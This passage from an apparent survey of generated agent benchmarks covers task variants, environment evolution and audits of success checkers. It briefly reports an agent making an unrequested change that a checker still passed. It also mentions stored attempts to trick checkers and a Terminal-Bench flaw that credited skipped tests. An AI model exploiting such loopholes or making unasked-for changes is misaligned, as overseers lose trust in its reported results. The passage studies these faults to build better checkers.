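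Keren and colleagues tested the solving agent on original τ²-bench tasks that other researchers had since reviewed. The agent rejected all eight invalid airline tasks and, judging from the published percentages, seven of the nine invalid retail tasks. It also rejected 25% of the valid airline tasks and 17% of the valid retail tasks.

They conclude that a task that passes is almost certainly valid, since at least 97% of the accepted tasks were. But as with AgentPerturb's verifier, that share depends on how many candidates are invalid before the check, and only about a tenth of the retail tasks in this test were invalid. If half of a generator's candidates were invalid, the same error rates would leave about a fifth of the accepted tasks invalid. Keren and colleagues don't report how many candidates were invalid before this check, but they read all 15 tasks that every tested agent failed and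 found them valid.

The harder variants go through the policy review and the solving agent again. If a variant keeps failing, a model writes a milder version without planned traps or confusing records. If that fails too, the base task goes into the benchmark unchanged.

The fallback ensures a complete benchmark, but it leaves perturbation strength uneven. Some tasks may be full variants, others mild ones and others unchanged, and Keren and colleagues don't report how many there are of each. Generating all 278 tasks cost $725, or about $2.60 per task.

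### When the wording no longer requires the reference calls

The variant keeps the base task's reference calls, so the checker compares the agent's final database with the same expected database in both tasks. This check is correct only if the new instruction still leads a competent agent to make the same changes.

One published airline task has ten reference calls. Three of them change the database by moving a delayed flight, adding two bags to another reservation and sending a certificate. In the base task, the customer chooses flights HAT500 and HAT600 and asks the agent to add two bags. In the variant, the customer wants a one-stop flight via Chicago, has no flight numbers, and is instructed to ask about adding the bags and whether there is a charge.

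An agent could answer that the bags are free without adding them to the booking. If the simulated customer doesn't then ask for them, the missing bags cause a false fail. The flight change could also cause a false fail if the database has two routes through Chicago that day.

A retail variant has a similar problem. The customer wants to cancel an order because it is "too expensive", but the reference call lists the reason as "ordered by mistake". The customer gives that reason only if the agent rejects the first one or refuses to offer a discount. An agent might reasonably record "no longer needed", another reason the shop allows. If the database stores the reason, the checker will reject a cancellation that did what the customer wanted.

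The solving agent may miss these faults because of its hints. If the hints include a call that adds bags, the agent can offer to add them even if the customer never clearly asks. A second set of rollouts without hints would test the wording better. If several agents reach the same final state and it differs from the reference, the instruction probably describes a different outcome. Pu and colleagues similarly used repeated, matching failures to find altered tasks with a different answer.

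Calls that only read data raise a different issue, because Keren and colleagues score agents on the final database alone. An agent can therefore skip such calls in the reference sequence. In the base version of the retail task, the customer asks for the list of product categories three times, once claiming to have closed it by accident. The variant mentions the categories only once. This doesn't affect the score, but the reference sequence no longer describes what the agent has to do.

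This matters for TASTE's coverage measure, which is based on those sequences. The measure is the share of unique runs among all runs of two to six consecutive tools. For the airline tasks, it rises from 0.37 in the original benchmark to 0.78. Keren and colleagues also calculated it from the shortest successful rollout of each task, and it rose from 0.43 to 0.80, so agents did follow more varied procedures in practice.

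Their other main measure, the average distance between two sequences, is less convincing. It rose from 3.76 to 8.42 for the airline tasks, but the sequences also grew from an average of 2.8 calls to 11.4, and longer sequences have more places to differ. Relative to their length, the new sequences are closer together than the old ones.

### What a solving agent leaves out

A benchmark that keeps only the tasks one agent can complete will lack the tasks that only other agents can complete. Suppose two agents can each complete 60 of 100 candidate tasks, but have only 40 of those tasks in common. If the developers keep the 60 that the first agent completes, it scores 100% and the second scores 40 / 60 = 67%, although they complete equally many of the 100 candidates.

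Strong agents do differ this much on individual tasks. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of about 100 software tasks, the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra correlated at only 0.42. They differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT on six.

The filter can also remove certain kinds of problem. *InfoSynth* (2026) generates programming problems with a language model and discards those the model can't write consistent tests for. The topics of the surviving problems showed no strong bias, but the discarded problems often had many interacting constraints or needed exact numerical answers.

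TASTE's hints weaken this bias because they let the solving agent complete tasks it would otherwise fail. But the fallback adds to it by replacing valid variants with milder versions when they are too hard for Gemini 3 Flash even with hints. Using more than one solving agent would help, provided a task passed when any of them completed it. People could also review the rejected tasks, as Yao and colleagues did with tasks their agent rarely completed.

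### Harder tasks and fragile agents

The table shows success on the original tasks and on TASTE's, with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulated customer.

| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 64% | 67% → 54% | 81% → 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% → 49% | 92% → 59% | 55% → 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% → 34% | 88% → 44% | 90% → 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 49% → 41% | 47% → 47% | 53% → 48% |
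| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% → 21% | 79% → 36% | 35% → 27% |
| Qwen 32B | 50% → 13% | 48% → 27% | 40% → 38% |

The paper's summary reports a larger fall for Gemini 3 Flash, from 82–94% to 28–61%, but the 28% is the share of airline tasks it completed in all three attempts. For single attempts, the lower range should be 44–61%.

Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell by more than half on the new airline tasks, even though it had already completed them as the solving agent. This may be because the traps were planned by Gemini 3 Pro, a related model that may share its weaknesses. Scores also depended on which model played the customer. When GPT-5.2 did, Gemini 3 Flash scored 56% on the new airline tasks instead of 34%, while the GPT-5.2 agent scored 34% instead of 49%.

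The generated tasks are different tasks from the originals, and TASTE's airline tasks have four times as many reference calls, so these drops are not evidence that the agents are fragile. An agent could fail every ten-step task and still be unaffected by a change in wording.

Comparing TASTE's base tasks with their harder variants is closer to a robustness test, because each pair has the same goal and reference calls. For two agents on the airline and retail tasks, success was 36% to 55% lower on the variants. But the variants test additional skills, such as refusing a forbidden request or questioning a false claim. They also change the customer's behaviour, the wording and the database at once, so the drop can't be attributed to any one change. Testing one variant with only the confusing records and another with only the uncooperative customer would separate two of these effects.

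BeTaL has no such pairs because it generates new tasks for every setting. Its generator could make them if an experimenter kept the route and customer fixed and changed only the number of bags.

Harder tasks don't necessarily distinguish agents better. Keren and colleagues also adapted TASTE to AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate apps. Four agents scored between 42% and 88% on 24 original tasks. They all scored 84% or 86% on TASTE's 50 base tasks, and between 50% and 60% on the harder variants. The original tasks separated the weakest agent from the others much more clearly than the variants did.

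## ProEvolve: changing tools, data and schemas together

TASTE writes new tasks for a fixed set of tools, but in real software the tools change too. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the published versions of 515 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a shared standard. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

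Changing one tool can break the tasks and reference solutions that depend on it. Suppose a shop removes the only tool that looks up an order by its number. The tool for exchanging a product still runs, but it needs a product code that the agent can no longer find. Every task involving an exchange may now be impossible, and every reference solution that calls the removed tool will crash. Renaming the tool instead would keep the tasks possible but still break the reference solutions.

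An update can also change what a tool call does without causing an error. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) documents that a call to create a code repository, given only a name, makes the repository public in version 1.3.0 of GitHub's MCP server and private in version 1.4.0. A stored reference solution that makes this call would run on both versions but leave different end states.

*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents ProEvolve, which tries to make such changes without leaving anything broken. A language model plans and codes each change, and an explicit graph records what depends on what. ProEvolve rewrites the tools, the data behind them and the tasks, whereas AgentPerturb edits only what the agent reads about its tools.

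### The environment as a graph

A schema lists the fields that one type of record has. In ProEvolve's graph, each node is one field, such as `User.user_id` or `Order.order_id`. A directed edge is either a relation between two fields or a step that a tool makes possible. If a tool takes an order number and returns the products in that order, an edge labeled with the tool's name leads from the order number field to the product field. Following the edges from what a customer knows, such as an email address, shows what an agent could find out.

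ProEvolve starts with one environment and applies a series of changes, each producing a new version from the previous one. Each change must keep everything it doesn't explicitly remove and update every schema, tool and record that depends on the changed part. ProEvolve has three kinds of change.

| Operation | What it does | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Adds a capability | Price alerts, with four new types of record and seven new tools |
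| Saturation | Adds a shortcut across several existing steps | One tool that returns all the refunds for an order |
| Deprecation | Removes a capability | The shopping cart goes offline, which removes five fields, seven edges and five tools |

For a new capability, the language model takes the role of a product manager and proposes a feature that the current system can't support. For a shortcut, a program walks through the graph to collect multi-step paths, and the model picks which ones should get their own tool. For a removal, the model chooses from a list of candidates, with instructions to prefer "medium" difficulty, where another route exists but the agent has to find it.

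An experimenter can therefore measure the size of an edit exactly by counting the fields, edges and tools it changes. The model assigns the difficulty label before any agent has run, so that label is only a guess.

The graph can also be wrong, since a language model composed the initial version from the starting environment's schemas and tools. In a published airline example, the model removes the direct-flight search tool and lists eight edges to delete. Three of them also belong to other tools, including the one-stop flight search, which stays. If a program deleted all eight, the graph would lose steps that the environment still offers.

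### Adding payment by instalments

One of Li and colleagues' examples adds "buy now, pay later" to an online shop. They name a new record type, `InstallmentPlan`, and a tool, `get_installment_schedule`. The other details below are illustrative, but they follow the rules in ProEvolve's prompts.

1. The model describes the need, for example that a customer wants to pay for a $120 order in four parts, and lists what the shop lacks.
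2. It edits the graph. `InstallmentPlan` gets fields for its own identifier, the order's identifier, the number of payments and the amount still due. New edges connect orders to plans and plans to payment dates, and each edge names the tools that use it. Every new type of record must have an identifier, and a reference to another record must point to an identifier that exists.
3. A coding model compares the old graph with the new one and writes the difference as code. It adds a table for the plans, one tool that creates a plan and another that returns its schedule.
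4. A model turns the same difference into tests. A $120 order in four parts should give four payments of $30, and an order number that doesn't exist should give an error.

The graph matters most in step 2. Without it, a coding model could write a schedule tool that works but requires a plan identifier that no other tool returns. Before any code is written, ProEvolve checks that every new tool is reachable from something the user can supply and rejects edits that fail this check.

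The remaining checks start with the ones that need the least compute. A program compiles the code and then runs the tests, and the coding model gets up to three attempts to repair any failure. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then checks whether the change does what was planned. All earlier model steps use Claude Opus 4.5.

The tests have two weaknesses. The same model writes the code and the tests from the same graph, so the same misreading of a feature can end up in both. The model's instructions also require it to replace the database with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared answers. Such a test can show that the tool sent a request to save a plan, but not that a later call can read the plan back.

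### Tasks as pieces of the graph

ProEvolve generates each task from a connected piece of the current graph, so a task can only require tools and data that exist in the current version. In a published example, the piece runs from a customer to an order, a product and an exchange request, and includes the three tools that link them. A model turns this into a story in which Susan Morales ordered a purple swimsuit, received a grey one and wants to exchange it. The pipeline then creates the records the story needs, including an order with the wrong colour.

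Next, a reference run follows the path with the real tools. At each step, called a state, the pipeline writes a request for the customer to make and stores the facts that the tools returned. During the test, Claude Opus 4.5 plays the customer. It makes the next request only after the agent has obtained the facts for the current one. Otherwise, it makes the current request again.

If the task has *T* states, and *s*ₜ is 1 when the agent satisfies state *t* and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

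*C* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*_T) / *T*

Suppose Susan's task has a fourth state, in which she asks when the new swimsuit will arrive. The agent identifies her and finds the order but fails to start the exchange. She never asks that question, so the score is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 50%.

Li and colleagues judge facts instead of exact calls because the calls change between versions. An agent in the original shop might look up each return request for an order and add up the refunds, while an agent in the next version can get the same figures from the new shortcut. A checker with a stored list of calls would reject one of these agents. Similarly, after a removal, an agent that can no longer search for direct flights can search for all flights and ignore those with a stop.

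ProEvolve takes the facts from what the tools return and what the agent writes. It does not compare the final database with an expected one, so an agent that starts the right exchange but also cancels another order could get full marks.

Scores also depend on how many states a task has and where the agent fails. An agent stuck at the first of four states scores 0%, and one stuck at the last scores 75%. If an agent has an 80% chance of satisfying each state it reaches, its expected score is 59% on tasks with four states and 49% on tasks with six. A version with longer tasks would therefore look harder even if each state were no harder to satisfy.

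### Two hundred versions from one shop

The e-commerce environment starts with 1,000 products, 50 customers, 51 tools and 64 schemas. Li and colleagues ran 50 chains from it. Each chain adds a capability, then adds shortcuts, then removes something. They count four versions per chain and 15 tasks per version, which gives 200 versions and 3,000 tasks. For airline booking, they report 20 versions and 300 tasks.

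These totals count the starting shop 50 times. There are 150 changed e-commerce versions, with 2,250 tasks, and 15 changed airline versions.

Across the e-commerce chains, the number of distinct tools grew to 384 and the number of schemas to 201. If the 384 include the original tools, each chain added about seven new ones on average. New tools usually bring new procedures, so they vary the benchmark more deeply than new names and dates do. However, the changes always come in the same order, and no version removes something from the original shop, so the benchmark can't test how an agent handles a removal alone.

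Repeating the generation may not give the same versions. The prompt for new capabilities includes a number that is supposed to make each proposal unique, but it doesn't fix the model's choices the way a random seed fixes a program's. Li and colleagues set the temperature to zero and expect identical outputs, but Bjarnason and colleagues saw runs diverge at that setting. Storing the finished graphs and code is safer than relying on generating them again.

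In the first version of the paper (March 2026), the generated tests covered all of the modified code, and 90.83% of the tests passed. The team read 54 failures from 20 environments. In 39 cases the test itself was wrong, and the other 15 were minor faults, such as a tool that didn't reject invalid input.

The May revision also reports serious defects, such as missing tools or code that couldn't load, in six of the 150 e-commerce versions (4%) and two of the 15 airline versions (13%). None came from a shortcut step, which makes sense because shortcuts add no new types of record. Both airline defects came from removals, of which that domain had only five. ProEvolve discards defective versions and generates new chains to replace them.

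Li and colleagues say generation is cheap, but they report only the cost of running the agents. With four attempts per task, the full e-commerce set would take 12,000 conversations per model.

### Which comparisons hold the task fixed

The March experiment used only one of the 50 chains. Five models attempted each task four times, and the table shows their average scores when they had no memory of earlier tasks.

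| Model | Starting shop | After adding a capability | After adding shortcuts | After a removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56.4% | 64.6% | 77.1% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.6% | 46.3% | 62.3% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.9% | 51.7% | 49.0% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.8% | 63.3% | 46.0% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.7% | 57.2% | 54.3% | 45.3% |

It is fair to compare two models in the same column because they had the same tasks, but comparing one model's scores across a row is much riskier because the pipeline generates new tasks for every version.

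All five models scored lower after the removal, by 16 points on average, but each column has only 15 tasks, so this is weaker evidence that removals hurt than it appears. If the tasks' average success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the difference between two independent sets of 15 is 30 × √(2/15), or about 11 points. The five models' results also aren't independent, since a hard set of tasks lowers all their scores together. Using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks reduces this noise, but only if the difficulty labels are accurate.

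Li and colleagues report no error bars, arguing that a temperature of zero makes the outputs deterministic and that the trends reflect real differences between environments. However, even a deterministic agent would score differently on another 15 tasks.

*MCPEvol-Bench* keeps its 201 tasks the same while a language model edits the tool servers. GPT-5.4's score fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Adding or modifying tools lowered scores the most, while removing redundant ones had almost no effect. In ProEvolve's chain, by contrast, average scores rose slightly after the additions and fell after the removal. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because ProEvolve also changed its tasks and removed something agents might need. Keeping tasks fixed also has a risk, since an edit may make one impossible.

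ProEvolve's graph could provide the missing comparison. The first two changes only add things, so the starting shop's tasks should remain solvable in the next two versions. After a removal, the graph shows which tasks have lost a step and whether they can still be completed another way. Running the same tasks in all four versions would give matched pairs, with the tasks that don't involve the removed part as a control. Testing the new capability would still require new tasks.

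Even with fixed tasks, only neighbouring versions differ by a single operation. The last version differs from the starting shop by all three operations. A single operation can also be a large change, as with the price alerts, which added seven tools.

The memory experiment does hold the tasks fixed. The models repeated them with access to records of their last five conversations. This access raised the five models' average score by 2 points in the starting shop and lowered it by 5 after the removal. In that version, GPT-5 made 7.6 tool calls per task instead of 20.6, and its score fell from 45.4% to 40.7%.

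The May revision suggests that experience from earlier versions goes stale when tools and schemas change. This is plausible, but the design limits how much stale experience can affect scores. Each version has 15 tasks and the memory holds five conversations, so from the sixth task on, the memory contains nothing from the previous version. If only the first five tasks were affected, their scores would have to fall by about 15 points to lower the average by 5.

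### Errors that pass to later versions

Linked versions also inherit faults from earlier ones. ProEvolve discards a version only if a defect breaks the tools or the data model. It keeps versions with minor faults and builds later versions from them.

Suppose the instalment tool rounds each payment to the nearest cent. A $100 order in three parts gives three payments of $33.33, which add up to $99.99. The test splits $120 into four parts, which needs no rounding, so it passes and the fault remains. A later shortcut that reports what a customer owes will include the same error. So will the expected facts, because they come from a reference run with the same tools. An agent that works out the correct $100.00 may therefore fail, even though one that repeats the tool's figure passes.

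If each change has a 5% chance of introducing an unnoticed fault, about 14% of chains (1 − 0.95³) will contain at least one by the last version, after three changes. A fault in the starting environment is worse, because every chain inherits it.

ProEvolve's airline environment, for example, comes from τ²-bench. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) found that τ²-bench's airline tools don't release seats after a cancellation, which the code mentions only in a log message that agents never see. No reference solution in τ²-bench triggers this fault, so it has done little harm there. Nobody has shown that ProEvolve's copy still has the fault, but if it does, a new feature such as a waiting list for full flights would depend on wrong seat counts, and new tasks could trigger the fault.

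Some of the generated requests are impossible for other reasons. In Li and colleagues' analysis of failures, about 20% to 25% of the states that agents failed were infeasible. An impossible request also prevents the agent from scoring on later ones, because the customer never moves on to them. If the second of four requests is impossible, even a perfect agent scores 25%.

Rerunning the reference solutions would catch part of this. After each addition, a program could run the solutions to all earlier tasks in the new version and check that they still return the same facts. Any difference would point to a change that broke something it was supposed to leave alone. The check would not catch the missing cent, because that error would be the same every time.

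## Testing whether the success checkers still work

A passing reference solution shows only that the checker accepts one correct result. The checker may still accept wrong results or reject other correct ones. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested the checkers of AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday apps, and WorkArena, the predecessor of WorkArena++, on results already known to be right or wrong. Both benchmarks' checkers caught missing work and wrong values, but they accepted some runs that completed the task and also changed something nobody had asked for.

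### Correct work with something extra

Abrich made one edit by hand to each task's reference solution, such as leaving out the last change, altering a value or repeating the last change, and then ran the edited version from a clean start. Some edits are harmless. Liking a song twice, for example, adds no second record. A separate program therefore inspected the resulting data before the checker ran.

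The AppWorld part covered 48 tasks, three variants of each of 16 templates. The checkers accepted a repeated last change in 39 of them. In 33 of those cases, the repetition added nothing to the database, so Abrich did not count them as errors. The other six, all the variants of two templates, were false passes. In one template, the agent has to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The reference solution sends three requests, and the edited version sends one of them twice. In the other, the edited version adds the same song to a queue twice.

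The dinner and song checkers miss duplicates because neither counts the new records. The dinner checker stores the new requests in a lookup table, where a second identical request overwrites the first. The song checker compares sets of songs, and a set keeps only one copy of each song. The checker for "Send $50 to Alice" would catch a duplicate payment because the balance would be $20 instead of $70, but a checker that only looked for a $50 payment to Alice would miss it.

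Abrich repaired the templates by adding one test to each that requires exactly the right number of new requests or songs. The repaired checkers rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. They also accepted 13 earlier agent runs that the original checkers had passed. In one of those 13, the agent had started playing music without being asked, and the repaired checker still did not detect it.

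WorkArena's checker for web forms compares the requested fields with their expected values. To detect unrequested edits, a script in the page sets a flag if any other field changes. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When Abrich filled in one extra field and called the checker once after submission, the checker accepted all 36 edited runs that produced a usable result. These runs covered 12 fields on two of the four forms. Another 48 planned comparisons failed for technical reasons.

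The software that runs WorkArena calls the checker after every step, so Abrich also tested the 12 fields that way, filling one field per step. The checker now caught every extra field that was filled first, and all four drop-down menus even when they were filled last. It still gave full marks to all eight runs that filled an extra text or link field last. A browser reports a change to a text or link field only when the cursor leaves it. In these runs that probably happened on the click that submitted the form, just before the flag disappeared. A copy of the checker that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

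These counts are not error rates, because Abrich read the checkers' code first and designed the edits to find weak points. On AppWorld, the only unrequested change tested was a repeated last step. The fault may not have affected published scores. Of 249 AppWorld baseline runs from 2024 that created a payment request, 29 repeated the call, but all 29 failed anyway.

Other audits give some idea of how common such errors are. Abrich reports that Sun altered final states from three benchmarks, and that the checkers rejected 100 of 110 harmful changes. The ten they missed were all unrequested changes in ToolSandbox. Dong and colleagues looked for the opposite error, successful runs marked as failures, on five computer-use benchmarks and found it in 15.3% of 150 sampled failures.

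### Why a fault affects every variant of a template

A template's variants have different coworkers and amounts, but the same code compares the requests, so the lookup table discards a duplicate request whoever receives it. Across Abrich's edits, 109 combinations of template and edit had results for more than one variant, and in 107 of them all the variants got the same verdict.

The six false passes are therefore evidence of only two faults. Running more variants doesn't reduce the error from such a fault. If an agent sends a duplicate request in 10% of its rollouts and otherwise does everything correctly, the measured success rate on that template will be 10 points too high whether there are three variants or 3,000. However, testing one variant finds most faults of this kind, and a single repair fixes the fault in every variant.

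Some faults appear only with particular values, such as a calendar event that runs past midnight, so finding them requires variants with extreme values.

Another of Abrich's tests is especially useful for templates. It gives a task's checker a correct run of another task that differs in only one parameter, such as the amount or the recipient. For example, the checker for "Send $80 to Alice" should reject a run that correctly sends her $50. If it accepts that run, the expected values did not change along with the instruction. The AppWorld and WorkArena checkers rejected all 118 such runs.

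### Five conditions for admitting a task

An automatic generator can apply some of these tests to every task. *LegoEnv* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) creates business tasks by recombining apps, datasets and business rules. A language model writes the instruction, the checker and the reference solution, and the task must then meet five conditions.

In their notation, *W*₀ is the starting state, π is the reference solution, and *W*_π is the state after π has run. The checker is divided into assertions that describe required results (*V*⁺) and assertions that describe things that must not happen (*V*⁻). *a*(*W*) means that assertion *a* holds in state *W*, ¬ means "not", and π∖*s* is π without *s*, a step that changes data.

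In the payment example, *V*⁺ could contain "the log shows one $50 payment to Alice" and "the balance is $70", and *V*⁻ could contain "nobody else has received a payment".

| Condition | In symbols | Payment example |
|---|---|---|
| No required result exists at the start, and no prohibition is broken | ¬*a*(*W*₀) for every *a* in *V*⁺, and *a*(*W*₀) for every *a* in *V*⁻ | The log is empty and the balance is $120. The pre-paid variant fails here. |
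| The reference solution satisfies every assertion | *a*(*W*_π) for every *a* in *V*⁺ and *V*⁻ | Paying Alice satisfies all three. The impossible $200 variant fails here. |
| Every required result depends on some step | For every *a* in *V*⁺ there is a step *s* in π such that ¬*a*((π∖*s*)(*W*₀)) | Without the payment, the log stays empty and the balance stays at $120. |
| Every prohibition can be broken | For every *a* in *V*⁻ there is a state *W*′ such that ¬*a*(*W*′) | A payment to Bob breaks it. |
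| A reset restores the starting state | reset(*W*_π) = *W*₀ | The log is empty again and the balance is back to $120. |

The first two conditions are stricter versions of the two quick tests for invalid variants. For example, DigiWorld's triviality filter requires only that the checker as a whole reports failure at the start, while here every required result must be absent.

The third condition ensures that every required result depends on a step, but not that the checker detects every missing step. Suppose the user also asks the agent to mark Alice as a favourite contact. The reference solution does this, but the checker has no assertion about it. All five conditions hold, and an agent that skips the step still passes.

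A generator could add the reverse condition, that for every step *s* at least one assertion fails after π∖*s* (π with step *s* removed). A person would still have to review the exceptions. In nine of Abrich's WorkArena runs, for example, the checker correctly accepted a form with a field left out because the field's default was already the requested value.

Similarly, the fourth condition tests whether each prohibition can be broken, but not whether the prohibitions cover every unwanted change. A checker with AppWorld's duplicate-request fault could still meet all five conditions.

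### Valid solutions unlike the reference

The five conditions don't test the checker on any correct solution other than the reference. For example, the reference solution might add the memo "Dinner" to a payment, and the checker might require that memo, even though the instruction never mentions one. All five conditions would hold, but the checker would wrongly fail an agent that made the payment without the memo.

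Faults like this were common in LegoEnv. Jiang and colleagues had a model attempt 4,662 admitted tasks eight times each, and it never passed 1,324 of them (28%). A diagnosis agent then read the failed attempts. It attributed 52% of the 1,324 failures to the checker and 23% to missing or inconsistent data or tools, and judged the other 25% of the tasks to be sound but difficult. By that count, about 21% of the admitted tasks were faulty, even though they had met all five conditions.

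In one faulty task, the agent had to write a work log for each of four properties. The instruction allowed separate documents, but the checker required all four names to be in a single document. The repaired checker accepts either arrangement. Other checkers contradicted a visible instruction, contained an arithmetic error or required an exact value that the instruction didn't state.

The 997 repairs came from only 33 root causes, because the tasks share parts much as variants share a template. After the repairs, the share of tasks with at least one success rose from 71.6% to 88.3%. Making a checker too lenient also raises the success rate, so the increase doesn't prove that all the repairs were right.

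The diagnosis covered only tasks on which all eight attempts failed, so it would have missed a checker that wrongly rejected seven valid solutions and accepted the eighth. TASTE's rule that a solving agent must complete each task would miss such a checker too. Neither method looks for checkers that pass failed attempts.

### Breaking the checker on purpose

A collection of right and wrong results tests a checker well only if it covers everything the checker examines. Programmers assess their tests with mutation testing, in which they introduce a fault into the code and see whether any test fails. Abrich introduced faults into solutions to test the checker, whereas *VerifierBench* introduces them into the checker to test the collection of results.

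Suppose someone deletes the balance test from the payment checker. If every stored result still gets the same verdict, the stored results can't show that the test is missing. Adding a result in which the agent pays Alice but also moves $20 into savings fixes this, because the original checker rejects it and the altered one accepts it.

VerifierBench has 222 tasks with 4,993 stored results, which include the reference solutions, 1,344 valid alternatives, 2,629 ordinary errors and 798 attempts to trick the checker. Applying rules such as "stop testing for required inputs" or "always accept" to the original checkers produced 1,410 altered ones. All 1,410 met the requirement to give a different verdict from the original on at least one stored result, where a crash did not count as a different verdict.

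This shows that the stored results exercise the checks that the rules altered, but it can't reveal a missing check. For example, AppWorld's dinner checker failed to count requests. Deleting lines from the checker would not have revealed this flaw, and finding it took a wrong result containing a duplicate request. VDL has the same limit because it runs unchanged tests on rewritten code, so any gap in the original tests remains.

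VerifierBench also requires the stored results to expose three useless checkers: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution. Exposing the third takes a valid solution that differs from the reference, and LegoEnv's five conditions do not require one.

The project started with 267 tasks and dropped 45 (17%) because of faults in the source benchmarks. But 35 of those faults came from the same Terminal-Bench program, which counted skipped tests as passed. In three of the software-repair tasks, an empty test report earned full credit.

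### When the test itself fails

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tests checkers for tasks in which the environment changes while the agent is working. In one task, the agent approves an insurance claim, and the policy's limit changes after the agent has seen the limit. The correct amount is either the current limit or the claim minus the deductible, whichever is smaller.

Before any model attempts a task, Kadu and colleagues run scripted agents on it. A correct script must pass, and a deliberately flawed one, such as a script that uses the old limit, must fail. They do this for every generated variant, because a good template can still produce a variant that doesn't catch the flaw. Suppose the claim minus the deductible is $800 and the limit falls from $1,000 to $900. Both limits give an answer of $800, so the flawed script passes. If the limit falls to $700 instead, the correct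 amount is $700, and the flawed script fails because it approves $800.

Each EnvOS test can end in a pass, a violation or a "monitor error", which means that the test couldn't run and blocks the task from being used. Ten test cases that Kadu and colleagues fixed in advance and ran only once show why the third outcome is needed. The checker rejected all five corrupted results and accepted four of the five valid ones. The fifth valid case never reached the checker, because the program that prepared it treated curly brackets in the data as its own placeholders and stopped with an error.

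If the program had treated every error as a rejection, this case would have looked like a false fail, and the same mistake with a corrupted result would have looked like a successful detection. Kadu and colleagues counted the case as a miss. They did not repair and rerun it, because the repaired case would no longer have been a test fixed in advance. They report that eight of the ten expectations were met. The other miss was not a checker error either, because the checker had rejected a corrupted result for the expected reason and also for a second, valid one.

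The first version of Abrich's WorkArena audit had a similar problem. In nine runs, the audit program overwrote the serial number that the checker expected, and Abrich counted all nine as false passes. Rereading the code revealed the fault, which none of the automatic steps had caught.

Results also depend on who designs the corrupted runs. Kadu and colleagues' evaluation system met every expectation in the set they used during development. They then gave a Gemini agent their rules, the data format and some saved runs, and had it design test cases. The system caught 25 of the agent's 39 corrupted runs, accepted 12 as clean and gave no verdict on two. It also rejected three of 16 valid runs. The researchers dispute 19 of the agent's expected verdicts, so some of these apparent errors may not be real. Even so, someone other than the checker's author should write at least some of the wrong results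 used to test it.

### Checkers that a model writes or edits

Some generators have a language model write a checker for each new task, which makes testing more important. *VerifierBench* had 19 models write checkers from only the instruction and the environment, without a reference solution. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79% to 96% of wrong results but accepted only 21% to 70% of right ones. The checkers written by GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, accepted 67% of right results and rejected 95% of wrong ones.

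For tasks that depend on the environment's state, the models' checkers accepted an average of 28% of correct results, compared with 79% for tasks that only require the right tool calls. In one banking task, the checker rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted tools omitted a harmless query. The model's own tests had never included that query.

Detailed records for nine models show that 88% to 96% of the false fails came from checkers that rejected everything. Running a reference solution would expose all of these checkers. A generator that also writes and runs a reference solution therefore has a much easier problem than the models in this experiment.

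Editing an existing test is a smaller job, but models make mistakes there too. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to change SWE-bench tests so that they contradicted the issue description. One kind of edit changed a single expected value, and the other added a second test that contradicted an existing one. After a successful edit, the tests should reject both the original fix and an empty change to the code, so Zhong and colleagues ran both and removed every edit for which either one passed. This removed 8.8% of the changed-value edits and 3.4% of the added-test edits.

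The true share of bad edits may be higher, because an edit that broke the test file would make every solution fail and would therefore pass this filter. Ordinary variants, which are supposed to be solvable, go through the two quick tests for invalid variants instead, and those would also catch a broken test file.

### When a rubric replaces the program

Some tasks end in a report or a recommendation, which a judge model grades against a list of criteria called a rubric. The criteria can depend on the task's data, as a program's expected values do. But they are ordinary sentences, so it is easy to overlook one that no longer fits after a generator changes the data.

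In the acquisition task from APEX-Agents, the deal adds (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = $5,871.6 million in value. Suppose a generator changes the buyer's valuation from 17.1 to 4.0 times earnings, which is less than the 4.5 times it pays for the other company. The deal then adds (4.0 − 4.5) × 466 = −$233 million, so it destroys value. A program can easily replace the old amount in a criterion. But if the rubric also had the criterion "recommends the acquisition", a program that only updates numbers would leave it unchanged, and the rubric would reward the wrong advice.

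The author can avoid this by writing the criterion as a rule, such as "recommends the acquisition if it adds value, and otherwise advises against it". A program then uses the data that fills in the task to work out which case applies.

The test that swaps correct runs between variants also works for rubrics. A correct answer to the new variant should get full marks on the new variant's rubric. The correct answer to the base task should lose marks on exactly the criteria whose answers have changed. If the base answer still gets full marks, the rubric did not change with the data.

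The judge's own errors complicate this test. Vidgen and colleagues measured 98.5% agreement between the judge and experts. Even at that rate, if errors were independent, the judge would get at least one verdict wrong in 1 − 0.985¹⁰ = 14% of the answers it graded on ten criteria. An experimenter should therefore have the judge grade each answer several times, and read the criteria on which its verdicts differ, before blaming the rubric.
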